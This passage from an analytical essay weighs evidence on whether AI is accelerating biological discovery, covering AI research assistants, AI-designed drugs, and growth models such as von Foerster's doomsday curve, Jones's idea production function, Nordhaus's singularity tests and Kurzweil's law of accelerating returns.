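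The same article summarises a dispute over who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying these enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its work but had shared some of it with Claude, and Mestre worries that Anthropic used that material for training. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication that described the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many researchers already knew about such systems. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the find "genuinely intriguing".

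Press coverage changed within days. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) attributed the claim to Anthropic. In Smithsonian magazine, Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) treated the discovery as a major advance because the AI had worked mostly on its own. By then, The Irish Times had republished the New York Times story as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) put the dispute in its headline.

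Unlike the unnoticed breakthrough, this enzyme system has no known function, yet it made international news. The coverage was due to who or what had found it rather than its importance to biology, which is another reason not to measure discovery by headlines.

The find is also poor evidence for a large overall speed-up. Claude took less than a day to get as far as the Copenhagen team had in years, though the team was presumably also doing other things. But neither had yet published an account of what the enzymes do. Finding that out takes experiments, and for the protein GAA1 it took biologists 19 years. Suppose the search would have taken people two months and understanding the system takes another ten years. Cutting the search to a day then shortens the whole project by less than 2 per cent.

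### AI research assistants

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses several agents built on the company's Gemini model to generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. His team had worked on the question for years and had an answer it hadn't yet published. In two days the system ranked the same answer first: the DNA uses tails from various viruses to enter new hosts.

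The BBC reported that AI had solved in two days a superbug problem that had taken scientists years, but those years included the experiments that proved the answer, none of which the AI did. New Scientist later pointed out that the team had published a key part of the answer in a 2023 paper that the system could access. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. That skill is useful, and Amodei thinks it is what was missing during the 25 years of CRISPR. Having the system at the start would have saved the team time, but they would still have needed to run the experiments.

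In another test, Gary Peltz at Stanford University asked the co-scientist for drugs that might treat liver scarring. Two of the three kinds of drug it suggested reduced scarring in laboratory-grown human liver tissue, while two drugs that Peltz had chosen did not. A specialist told New Scientist that researchers already knew that the AI's choices acted against scarring, so the result was evidence of good judgement more than of a new discovery.

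Biomni, from Kexin Huang and colleagues at Stanford, is more like a general assistant. It connects a language model to about 150 specialised tools and 59 databases, and writes code to analyse data or plan an experiment. In one trial it planned how to insert a gene into bacteria. A person followed the plan at the bench, and sequencing showed that the bacteria carried the right DNA. Biologists do this every day, so the trial revealed nothing new about biology. The gain is in labour, because a scientist who no longer has to plan the experiment can start another.

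Some laboratories have also connected AI to robots. In February 2026, OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. A robotic laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the model used the results of earlier rounds to choose the mixtures for later ones. The cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent. People still prepared the materials and looked after the machines. The task suited robots because each test was quick and gave a clear number, but the experiment also improved the sort of basic tool whose cost McCarty thinks limits biology as a whole.

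### AI-designed drugs

Drugs offer a stricter test because they are judged by whether patients get better. The table lists five well-known cases, with results announced by the end of 2025. "AI" refers to rather different kinds of software across these cases.

| Drug and disease | What the software did | Furthest stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib, COVID-19 | Suggested an existing arthritis drug | Approved in 2022 | Fewer deaths in trials |
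| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped chemists select a new molecule, using physics simulations and machine learning | Phase 3 | Succeeded in two trials |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Picked the protein to target and designed the molecule | Phase 2 | Promising in a small trial |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked an existing compound from images of cells | Phase 2 | Company stopped development |
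| BEN-2293, eczema | Picked the proteins to target | Phase 2 | No benefit over placebo |

Rentosertib had the most help from AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for the final tests before human trials, which the company says usually takes two and a half to four years. People made the molecules, tested them on cells and animals, and ran a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. When these results appeared in 2025, the project was about six years old and the drug still needed larger trials. The time saved, one to two and a half years out of more than a decade, is close to what we would expect from the arithmetic.

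A 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, had succeeded. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. The samples are small, and companies choose which molecules to call AI-discovered, but the pattern fits Scannell's argument about bad laboratory tests. Software can learn from plenty of past examples to avoid toxic or badly absorbed molecules, but it has much less data on which targets matter in human disease.

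### Why mathematics moved faster

By late 2026, AI had done far more in mathematics than in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) attributes this kind of difference to how easily solutions can be checked. A computer can check a proposed solution in mathematics and some kinds of programming almost for free, often as soon as an AI produces it, whereas each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

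Suppose an AI generates ideas of which one in 1,000 is right. If the ideas are proofs that a computer can check in one minute each, checking 1,000 takes 17 hours. If each idea instead needs a biological test that takes two weeks and costs $5,000, testing 1,000 one after another takes 38 years. A hundred laboratories could finish in 20 weeks, but the tests would still cost $5 million. And if 5 per cent of wrong ideas pass by chance, about 50 will pass along with the right one, and someone will have to test those again.

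So an AI can be an excellent mathematician even if it makes many bad guesses, but in biology it has to guess well. If one idea in 10 were right instead of one in 1,000, the expected number of tests per success would fall from 1,000 to 10. Better judgement could greatly speed up biology where researchers spend most of their time testing wrong ideas, but it would do little where they already have the right idea and must wait for mice to age.

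Fast checking also helps improve the AI, because a model can attempt millions of mathematical problems and learn from each result. Zitnik and colleagues describe feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. They write that AI scientists still often show only isolated examples of the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis.

AI has done best in the parts of biology where biologists had already done the experimental work. AlphaFold's developers could train and test it on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. The agents that found ART searched sequences that were already in a database. AI can use existing data very quickly, but the easy answers in that data eventually run out, and new ones then come only as fast as laboratories can run experiments.

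### Better instruments or more data

Amodei and McCarty both think biologists need better data more than they need more data. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in bulk, complains that even huge datasets of this kind don't show which cells the proteins came from, where in the cell they were, or what stage of its life the cell was in. Running existing machines on a thousand times more samples wouldn't answer those questions.

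McCarty gives the example of glycoRNAs, RNA molecules with sugars attached, which seem to play a part in signalling between cells. Nobody had seen them until a few years ago because the standard methods for studying RNA filtered them out. No AI could have found them in the existing data, however much there was.

Most methods also kill the cell and record only one moment, so biologists must infer how cells change from snapshots. A newer technique called Live-seq draws a tiny sample out of a living cell, which biologists can examine again later. A model trained on such data could learn how cells change over time, which it would need to know to predict a drug's effect.

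Better instruments can also make data cheap enough to change what biologists attempt. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping all the connections in a mouse brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. The non-profit E11 Bio hopes to develop technology that could do it for under $100 million. Improvements to ordinary methods might matter as much. McCarty points out that the United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers, so making a method that most of them use even 10 per cent faster could save millions of hours a year.

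If AI speeds up biology by anything like tenfold, it will most likely do so by inventing quicker or more informative experiments. These would shrink the part that the formula otherwise holds fixed, whereas reading existing data faster changes only f and s. Nearly all the examples from 2025 and 2026 involve reading existing data faster, though the cheaper protein mixture is a modest exception.

### More output and less progress

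Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI might even slow science down. They cite evidence that the number of papers has multiplied while progress has not sped up. If the bottleneck is the attention scientists need to absorb and test new ideas, then helping them write more papers would not relieve it and could make it worse.

They also worry that researchers who use tools they don't understand can make mistakes faster than anyone corrects them. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier collected hundreds of papers, from many fields, that reported misleadingly good results because information from the test data had leaked into the training of a machine-learning model.

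Their third argument is that biologists might settle for models that predict well and stop looking for explanations. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions quite well while believing that everything circled the Earth, and they improved their predictions by adding more circles to the model. With modern AI, they could have kept improving those predictions for centuries, with even less reason to consider that the Earth moves.

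Adam Green wants models that restore diseased cells to health whether or not anyone can explain them, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Green has a good case when it comes to patients, since a drug that works is valuable even if nobody knows why. But the astronomers' circles could never have led to Newton's laws, and a predictive model of one disease may not help with the next. They disagree partly over whether the discovery rate should count knowledge that only a machine can use.

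The best evidence on how AI affects the breadth of research comes from an analysis of 41 million natural science papers by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, published in Nature in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and papers that cited the same AI work were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards problems that already have plenty of data.

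Part of the difference in output must reflect who adopts AI, because ambitious scientists in well-funded groups would publish more anyway. Most of the papers used older forms of machine learning, not agents. A 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics is a small loss if work on those topics really is three times as productive, but the narrowing matters more if the extra papers contain little that is new.

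Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied the use of language models in preprints, publishing their results in Science in December 2025. On bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, authors who appeared to use language models posted over 50 per cent more papers than similar authors who didn't. They also cited a wider variety of earlier work, including newer and less famous papers. So language models may broaden what scientists read, even if machine learning narrows what they study. The researchers also found that polished, complex writing, once a sign of a better paper, was now a sign of a worse one when AI had helped to write it. Reviewers who relied on such signs must now read more carefully, which adds to the backlog in peer review.

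AI agents need not favour crowded topics, because they lack the strong career reasons human biologists have to stay with well-known genes. The agents that found ART, for example, were examining little-studied enzymes. Whether AI broadens biology will depend heavily on what people ask it to look for, and on whether anyone then pays for experiments on unknown genes.

### Signs of a real change of pace

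Counts of papers, AI-generated hypotheses or candidate molecules would rise even if AI had no effect on the discovery rate. People's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work are also unreliable. In 2025 the research group METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed.

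The most direct measurement would be the time from the first report of a gene or protein to experimental proof of what it does. Tantoso and colleagues found no sign that earlier technology had shortened the first stage of that process in yeast, so a clear drop in the time taken after 2025 would be a notable change. ART could be one test case, with a start date of September 2026. Researchers could also record how quickly AI-assisted laboratories work out the functions of the yeast genes that biologists have ignored.

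In medicine, the most useful measure is the success rate in phase 2 trials. Researchers would need to compare AI-designed drugs with other drugs for the same diseases that entered trials in the same years, and include those that companies dropped without announcing it. If AI-designed drugs kept succeeding 40 per cent of the time, AI would have made drug candidates cheaper but not much better. A rise to 60 per cent would produce 50 per cent more successes from the same number of trials.

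A randomised trial could measure AI's effect on discovery itself. A funder could randomly assign research groups to receive AI agents and extra laboratory time, extra laboratory time alone, or neither. After three years, judges who didn't know the assignments would count the findings from each group that an independent laboratory had confirmed. If the groups with agents did no better than those with extra laboratory time alone, experiments would be the bottleneck. The trial would miss projects that take longer than three years, and the agents would be out of date by the end.

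## Testing a growth curve for a singularity

Biology could speed up tenfold without heading for a singularity. That depends on the shape of its growth curve, and one equation produces the two shapes that people most often confuse:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

A is the size of whatever is growing, such as a population or the stock of biological knowledge, and dA/dt is the amount added per year. If A is a running total of discoveries, dA/dt is the discovery rate. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^e. The constant k sets the initial pace, and e sets how strongly the growth rate depends on A.

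### Exponential and hyperbolic curves

If e is 0, the growth rate stays at k however large A becomes. Growth is exponential, and A is finite on every date.

If e is above 0, the growth rate rises as A rises. By the chain rule, A^(−e) changes at a rate of −eA^(−e−1) × dA/dt, which equals −ek. So A^(−e) falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after 1/(ekA₀^e) years, where A₀ is the starting value of A. Since A^(−e) can be zero only if A is infinite, A becomes infinite at that time.

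The table follows both curves with k = 0.05 and A starting at 1.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (e = 0) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.40 | 2.72 |
| Hyperbolic (e = 1) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | Infinite |

The exponential doubles every 13.9 years. On the hyperbola, 1/A starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 a year, so A doubles by year 10, again by year 15 and again by year 17.5, and becomes infinite in year 20. A smaller e only postpones that date, to year 200 when e = 0.1.

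In year 5 the curves differ by about 4 per cent, which is less than the error in any count of discoveries. Nobody knows k in advance either. A slightly faster exponential matches the hyperbola in years 0 and 5 and stays within about 1 per cent of it in between.

The yearly additions diverge sooner. In year 5 the hyperbola adds 38 per cent more than the original exponential. But yearly counts in biology can change by that much for other reasons. The number of new links between diseases and genes, for example, fell by about 40 per cent between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s.

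### Von Foerster's doomsday

The most famous hyperbola fitted to real data predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that this formula described them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The typical deviation from the curve was about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity.

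Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and grow faster still. In the general equation, e was about 1.

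They were confident about the extrapolation. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, while they had to extend a record of almost two thousand years by only 4 per cent. But on their curve, the population rose from under three billion to infinity within that 4 per cent.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
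|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still above the formula's prediction. It fell below soon afterwards. But its growth rate had peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and fallen below the formula's rate in the 1970s, so anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the failure coming about twenty years earlier.

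Food and space had not run out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula did leave this out, but the paper called for families of just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected a real doomsday and thought society would find a way to regulate itself. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

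Other curves also fit the population record. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the formula still fits reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that growth was exponential and very slow until around 1700, when it became hyperbolic. The hyperbolic curve has a singularity in 2030, but the population no longer follows it.

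### S-shaped curves

Exponential growth in the real world usually runs into a limit. The simplest equation for this adds a ceiling, M:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches M, growth stops. With k = 0.05 and a ceiling of 20, A reaches 1.27 in year 5, about 1 per cent below the exponential. In year 60 it is 10.3, about half the exponential's 20.1.

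Even a good hyperbolic fit to past biological discovery would not rule out a limit in the near future. World population grew roughly hyperbolically for more than two centuries before it began to level off.

### Estimating the exponent

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes testing for a singularity by plotting the logarithm of the yearly additions against the logarithm of the total. The slope of the line estimates 1 + e. If the additions double whenever the total doubles, the slope is 1 and growth is exponential. If they quadruple instead, the slope is 2. Evidence of a singularity requires a slope that exceeds 1 by more than the margin of error.

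Biology's records don't pass this test. The life-science literature has grown by a fairly steady 5 per cent a year since 1945, which gives a slope of about 1. For inherited diseases, the number of gene links found each year has fallen as the total has grown, so the recent slope is negative.

Even a slope above 1 would not show that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose a quantity grows by 10 per cent in one period, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on. It eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite on every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

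Knowledge has no natural unit, and the shape of its growth curve depends on the scale used. Exponential growth, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But a quantity that becomes infinite on a certain date does so on both scales, so the choice between them matters less when testing for a singularity. Ord warns, however, that some measures can become infinite when the underlying change is finite. If a machine stops making errors, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. Likewise, the number of genomes sequenced per dollar would become infinite if sequencing were free.

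Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how much data the test needs under ideal conditions. They assumed an observer who knows the initial pace of discovery and exactly when each discovery occurs. The observer also knows that e is either 0 or 0.39 and must decide which, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error whichever is true.

| Each discovery increases the total by | Discoveries needed | Share of the expected time to the singularity still left |
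|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 33% |
| 100% | 9 | 9% |

The ideal observer gets plenty of warning if progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes in a few large leaps, the observer can't be sure until most of the time before the singularity has passed. Real observers of biology would need far more data, since they don't know the true value of e and can't agree on what counts as a discovery.

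### The production of ideas

Fitting a curve to the past can't show why growth should continue. For that, economists use an equation for the production of ideas, which Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = d S^l A^p

A is now the stock of knowledge, S is research effort, and d is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are. The exponent l describes the effect of adding researchers. If l is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas, but l is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent p describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If p is positive, each discovery makes others easier. If p is negative, discoveries get harder because people make the easy ones first. If p is 0, the two effects cancel out.

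Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, d S^l A^(p−1). Suppose the number of human researchers grows by n per cent a year. This pushes the growth rate up, but if p is below 1, the growth of knowledge itself pulls it down. The two forces balance when knowledge grows at

g = ln / (1 − p)

where ln means l times n. If knowledge grows faster than this, the downward pull becomes stronger and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth picks up. With l = 0.75, p = −0.5 and 4 per cent more researchers each year, knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year. The discovery rate also rises by 2 per cent a year, so it accelerates, but only exponentially.

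If funders stop adding researchers, the growth rate falls towards zero. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, the discovery rate rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6. But if effort then returns to growing by 4 per cent a year, the growth rate of knowledge gradually falls back to 2 per cent. Biology would have gained decades of progress without runaway growth.

### The condition for a runaway

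The outcome changes if knowledge produces more researchers. Suppose that research effort is proportional to the stock of knowledge, so that S = cA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = d c^l A^(l+p)

This is the growth equation from the start of the section, with e = l + p − 1. Growth therefore reaches infinity only if l + p is greater than 1.

| l | p | l + p | Result when effort is proportional to knowledge |
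|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | The growth rate falls |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Infinity at a finite date |

Population growth may once have created this loop. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The loop ended when richer people began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher whenever it finds a way to run each copy more cheaply.

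Most published estimates of the exponents therefore concern AI software. Li and colleagues use central values of l = 1.40 and p = −0.01 from a 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. These add up to 1.39, which implies a runaway, but the uncertainty is large. A runaway requires the ratio l/(1 − p) to exceed 1, and one estimate gives a 90 per cent range of 0.73 to 2.09. Using a plausible distribution over that range, Li and colleagues put the probability of a ratio above 1 at 74 per cent.

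An l of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as many improvements, when researchers would be expected to get in one another's way. If l is at most 1, as Jones's model assumes, and p is −0.01, then l + p is at most 0.99, just short of a runaway. The conclusion for AI therefore depends on whether each researcher becomes more productive as the number of researchers grows.

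For biology there is a way to test the condition without knowing either exponent. The growth rate can be rewritten as

g = d (S/A)^l × A^(l+p−1)

If effort has grown faster than the knowledge it produces, S/A has risen. If the growth rate has still fallen and d has stayed the same, the second factor must have shrunk, so l + p must be below 1. American corn is an example. By Bloom and colleagues' broader measure, research effort grew more than fivefold over forty years, while yields at most doubled and their percentage growth slowed. So even if better corn had produced proportionally more corn breeders, there would have been no runaway growth. However, yields are only a rough measure of knowledge about corn, and AI might change all three constants.

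Most biological knowledge adds little to the supply of researchers (better corn doesn't produce more breeders), so biology lacks the feedback loop that the condition assumes. If improvements in AI supply the extra effort from outside, biology's growth depends on how fast that effort grows. With the same exponents as before, AI effort that doubled every year would make knowledge double every two years, which is very fast but still exponential.

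### Time around the loop

The equations also assume that each improvement takes effect immediately, which Ord argues makes a singularity look much easier to reach than it is. Suppose computers design their own successors, and each generation works twice as fast as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than a month, only six fit into four years. After that, one arrives each month and adds a finite amount, so growth never becomes infinite. A singularity requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time.

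Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which new AI systems take a fixed time to deploy. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. Growth can still be much faster than exponential. With their central exponents and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A doubles about every six months.

A loop in biology has a longer minimum time per round. A round that requires growing human cells can't shrink to minutes, and one that includes a clinical trial takes years. The loop can speed up until it reaches its minimum, and if each round then adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. A strict singularity would require researchers to replace the living material with something that has no such minimum, like a reliable simulation.

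Ord points out that a hyperbola could still describe a long stretch of growth before the model breaks down. He also points out that a tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The most thorough search for a singularity in real data comes from economics. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) defines a singularity as the point at which rapidly improving computers push economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Nordhaus argued that cheap computing alone is not enough, because people also need physical goods such as food. Growth accelerates if businesses can use more and more information in place of other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. Otherwise, the scarcity of those inputs limits growth.

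In one simulation, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10 per cent a year, and businesses can substitute it for labour fairly easily. Growth changes little for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from this model. He added a seventh, which tests whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose prices are falling fastest.

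| Sign of a singularity | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Slightly lower after 1990 than before | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, but only 0.5% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
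| Capital grows much faster than output | Slightly slower than output | Negative |
| Information takes a rising share of capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | Growth slowed after 2000 | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that the economy would not reach a singularity for roughly a century or more. This is the weakest part of the study, because growth toward a singularity is by definition not linear. On the hyperbola with k = 0.05, a straight line through years 0 and 5 predicts that A will reach 4 in year 45, but the curve reaches 4 in year 15. The negative results are more informative, since several of the trends were moving in the wrong direction for a singularity.

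Some economists are less sceptical than he is about the longer term. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed a range of growth models and found that growth would speed up dramatically if machines could do all the work of production. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study by Erdil and Besiroglu that gave even odds that AI would make growth about ten times faster by the end of the century.

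Nordhaus's data end in the early 2010s, before the recent advances in AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a similar set of tests every month. In July 2026 it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, namely capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. It rated four as mild evidence and six, including growth in output and productivity, as neutral. Overall, it found "no decisive evidence".

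The lab rates each indicator by comparing recent figures with the range it would expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, apart from random fluctuations. An indicator that has risen steadily for decades can therefore count as strong evidence without speeding up, and the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. The lab also dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because a real transformation could push that ratio either way, so Nordhaus's negative result on that test is weaker than it looked.

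### The same tests in biology

Nordhaus's central idea about substitution applies well to biology. Sequencing and computing have become far cheaper, while work with animals and patients has not. If information can replace that work, laboratories should spend a growing share of their budgets on sequencing and computing, and should need fewer animals and trials for each confirmed finding. If the share spent on animals and patients grows instead, those slow steps are holding research back. Itemised grant budgets and drug companies' project accounts could supply the figures.

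Three other tests could be adapted:

- **Productivity growth.** Researchers could count independently confirmed findings per scientist, under one rule for all years. A singularity requires the percentage growth of this figure to keep rising.
- **The share of capital.** The US National Science Foundation surveys universities on how much of their research spending goes on salaries, equipment and software. If machines were taking over research, the share for salaries should fall towards zero.
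- **The price of tools relative to wages.** Price lists for DNA synthesis, laboratory animals and robot time would show whether experiments are getting cheaper ever faster. The price of making DNA stopped falling around 2020, so on that measure the current answer is no.

Wages would be a poor test, because universities and funders set scientists' pay with little regard to how much each scientist discovers.

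## Judging whether faster biology is evidence for a singularity

Even if biologists are making discoveries faster every year, it takes a further argument to show that this is evidence of a singularity. The strength of that argument depends on which kind of singularity its supporters mean.

### Comparing likelihoods

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a singularity is coming. Suppose also that important discoveries would go unremarked with a probability of 0.9 on the way to a singularity and 0.8 under ordinary exponential growth. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, a singularity is coming in 200, and discoveries go unremarked in 180 of those. Discoveries also go unremarked in 640 of the other 800. A singularity is therefore coming in 180 of the 820 worlds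 where discoveries go unremarked, or 22 per cent. Observing that discoveries go unremarked should raise the person's estimate by only two percentage points.

The probabilities are invented, but the second one should be high. If the number of discoveries made each year grows by 5 per cent annually, it more than quadruples in 30 years, which means many discoveries that would once have made the front page no longer do. Kurzweil has also given a reason for indifference that would apply at any rate of discovery. According to a New Atlantis report from a 2009 conference on the singularity, he said that people dismiss advances such as genome sequencing once they understand how they work.

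Ten unremarked discoveries are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because a single cause, such as newspapers closing their science sections, could have kept them all off the front page. If the person treated the ten as independent, the belief would rise from 20 to 45 per cent, which is more than the evidence supports.

Better evidence would be something likely on the way to a singularity and unlikely otherwise. The probabilities in the table are again invented, and each row starts from a belief of 20 per cent.

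| Observation | Probability if a singularity is coming | Probability if not | Belief if observed | Belief if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important discoveries go unremarked | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| The discovery rate rises | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% | 8% |
| The growth rate of discoveries rises for 20 years, with no extra research effort | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% | 12% |

The last observation would be far more informative because neither steady exponential growth nor bigger budgets could explain it. Nobody has observed it in biology. The life-science literature has grown by a fairly constant percentage since 1945, and research effort has grown too.

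### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Faster biology is most relevant to the accelerating-change view, because that view predicts it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that any evolutionary process speeds up, since each stage supplies better methods for the next. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which speeds it up further.

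Biology has three roles in this theory. First, evolution was the earliest stage of the acceleration. Primitive cells took billions of years to develop, but major changes took only tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared. Then a species evolved that could make tools, and technology began to advance faster than biology. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls technological evolution a continuation of biological evolution. Second, biology is one of the fields that he expects to speed up. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. Critics expected it to take thousands of years at the speed of its early machines, but he says it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule. Third, he expected neuroscientists to scan the brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its design.

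Kurzweil's mathematical model covers only computers. Let W be knowledge of how to build them, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the amount spent on computing. He assumes that

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV

where a and b are constants. Together these give W a growth rate of abN. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. (The solution he prints is wrong, because its exponent rises only with the square of time, but the curve he fits to real computers is a true double exponential.) In his data, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000.

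The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. Bloom and colleagues found the opposite for computer chips, as well as for crops and drugs. The model also has no obvious equivalent in biology, where knowledge about cells doesn't make the cells divide faster.

Kurzweil predicts that the rate of progress in technology as a whole will double about every decade. In 2001 he concluded that a century of progress, at the pace of that time, would take only 25 years. That figure follows if every year in a decade is counted at the pace reached by the decade's end. Ten years at double the 2001 pace, ten at four times and five at eight times then add up to 100 years of progress. If the pace rises smoothly instead, a century's progress takes 30 years.

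Those 25 years have now passed, and by Kurzweil's law the pace should be 5.7 times what it was in 2001. Sequencing improved far more than that, with the cost of a human genome falling by a factor of about 180,000 by 2022. Discoveries and treatments fell well short. At its long-run growth rate, the yearly output of life-science papers rose a little over threefold. Annual drug approvals roughly doubled, and geneticists now link about 1.7 times as many diseases to genes each year as they did in the 1990s. Kurzweil could reply that he always meant chiefly information technologies, but then his law is about biological data, and faster data has not brought equally fast discovery.

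He replies to people who expect growth to run out that each method follows an S-shaped curve, and a new method takes over as the old one levels off. By his count, this has happened at least four times in computing. It happened in genetics too, when exome sequencing replaced family studies. But the search for retinal disease genes is now slower than it was before exome sequencing arrived. A new method may not arrive in time to keep growth going, and it may have less left to find.

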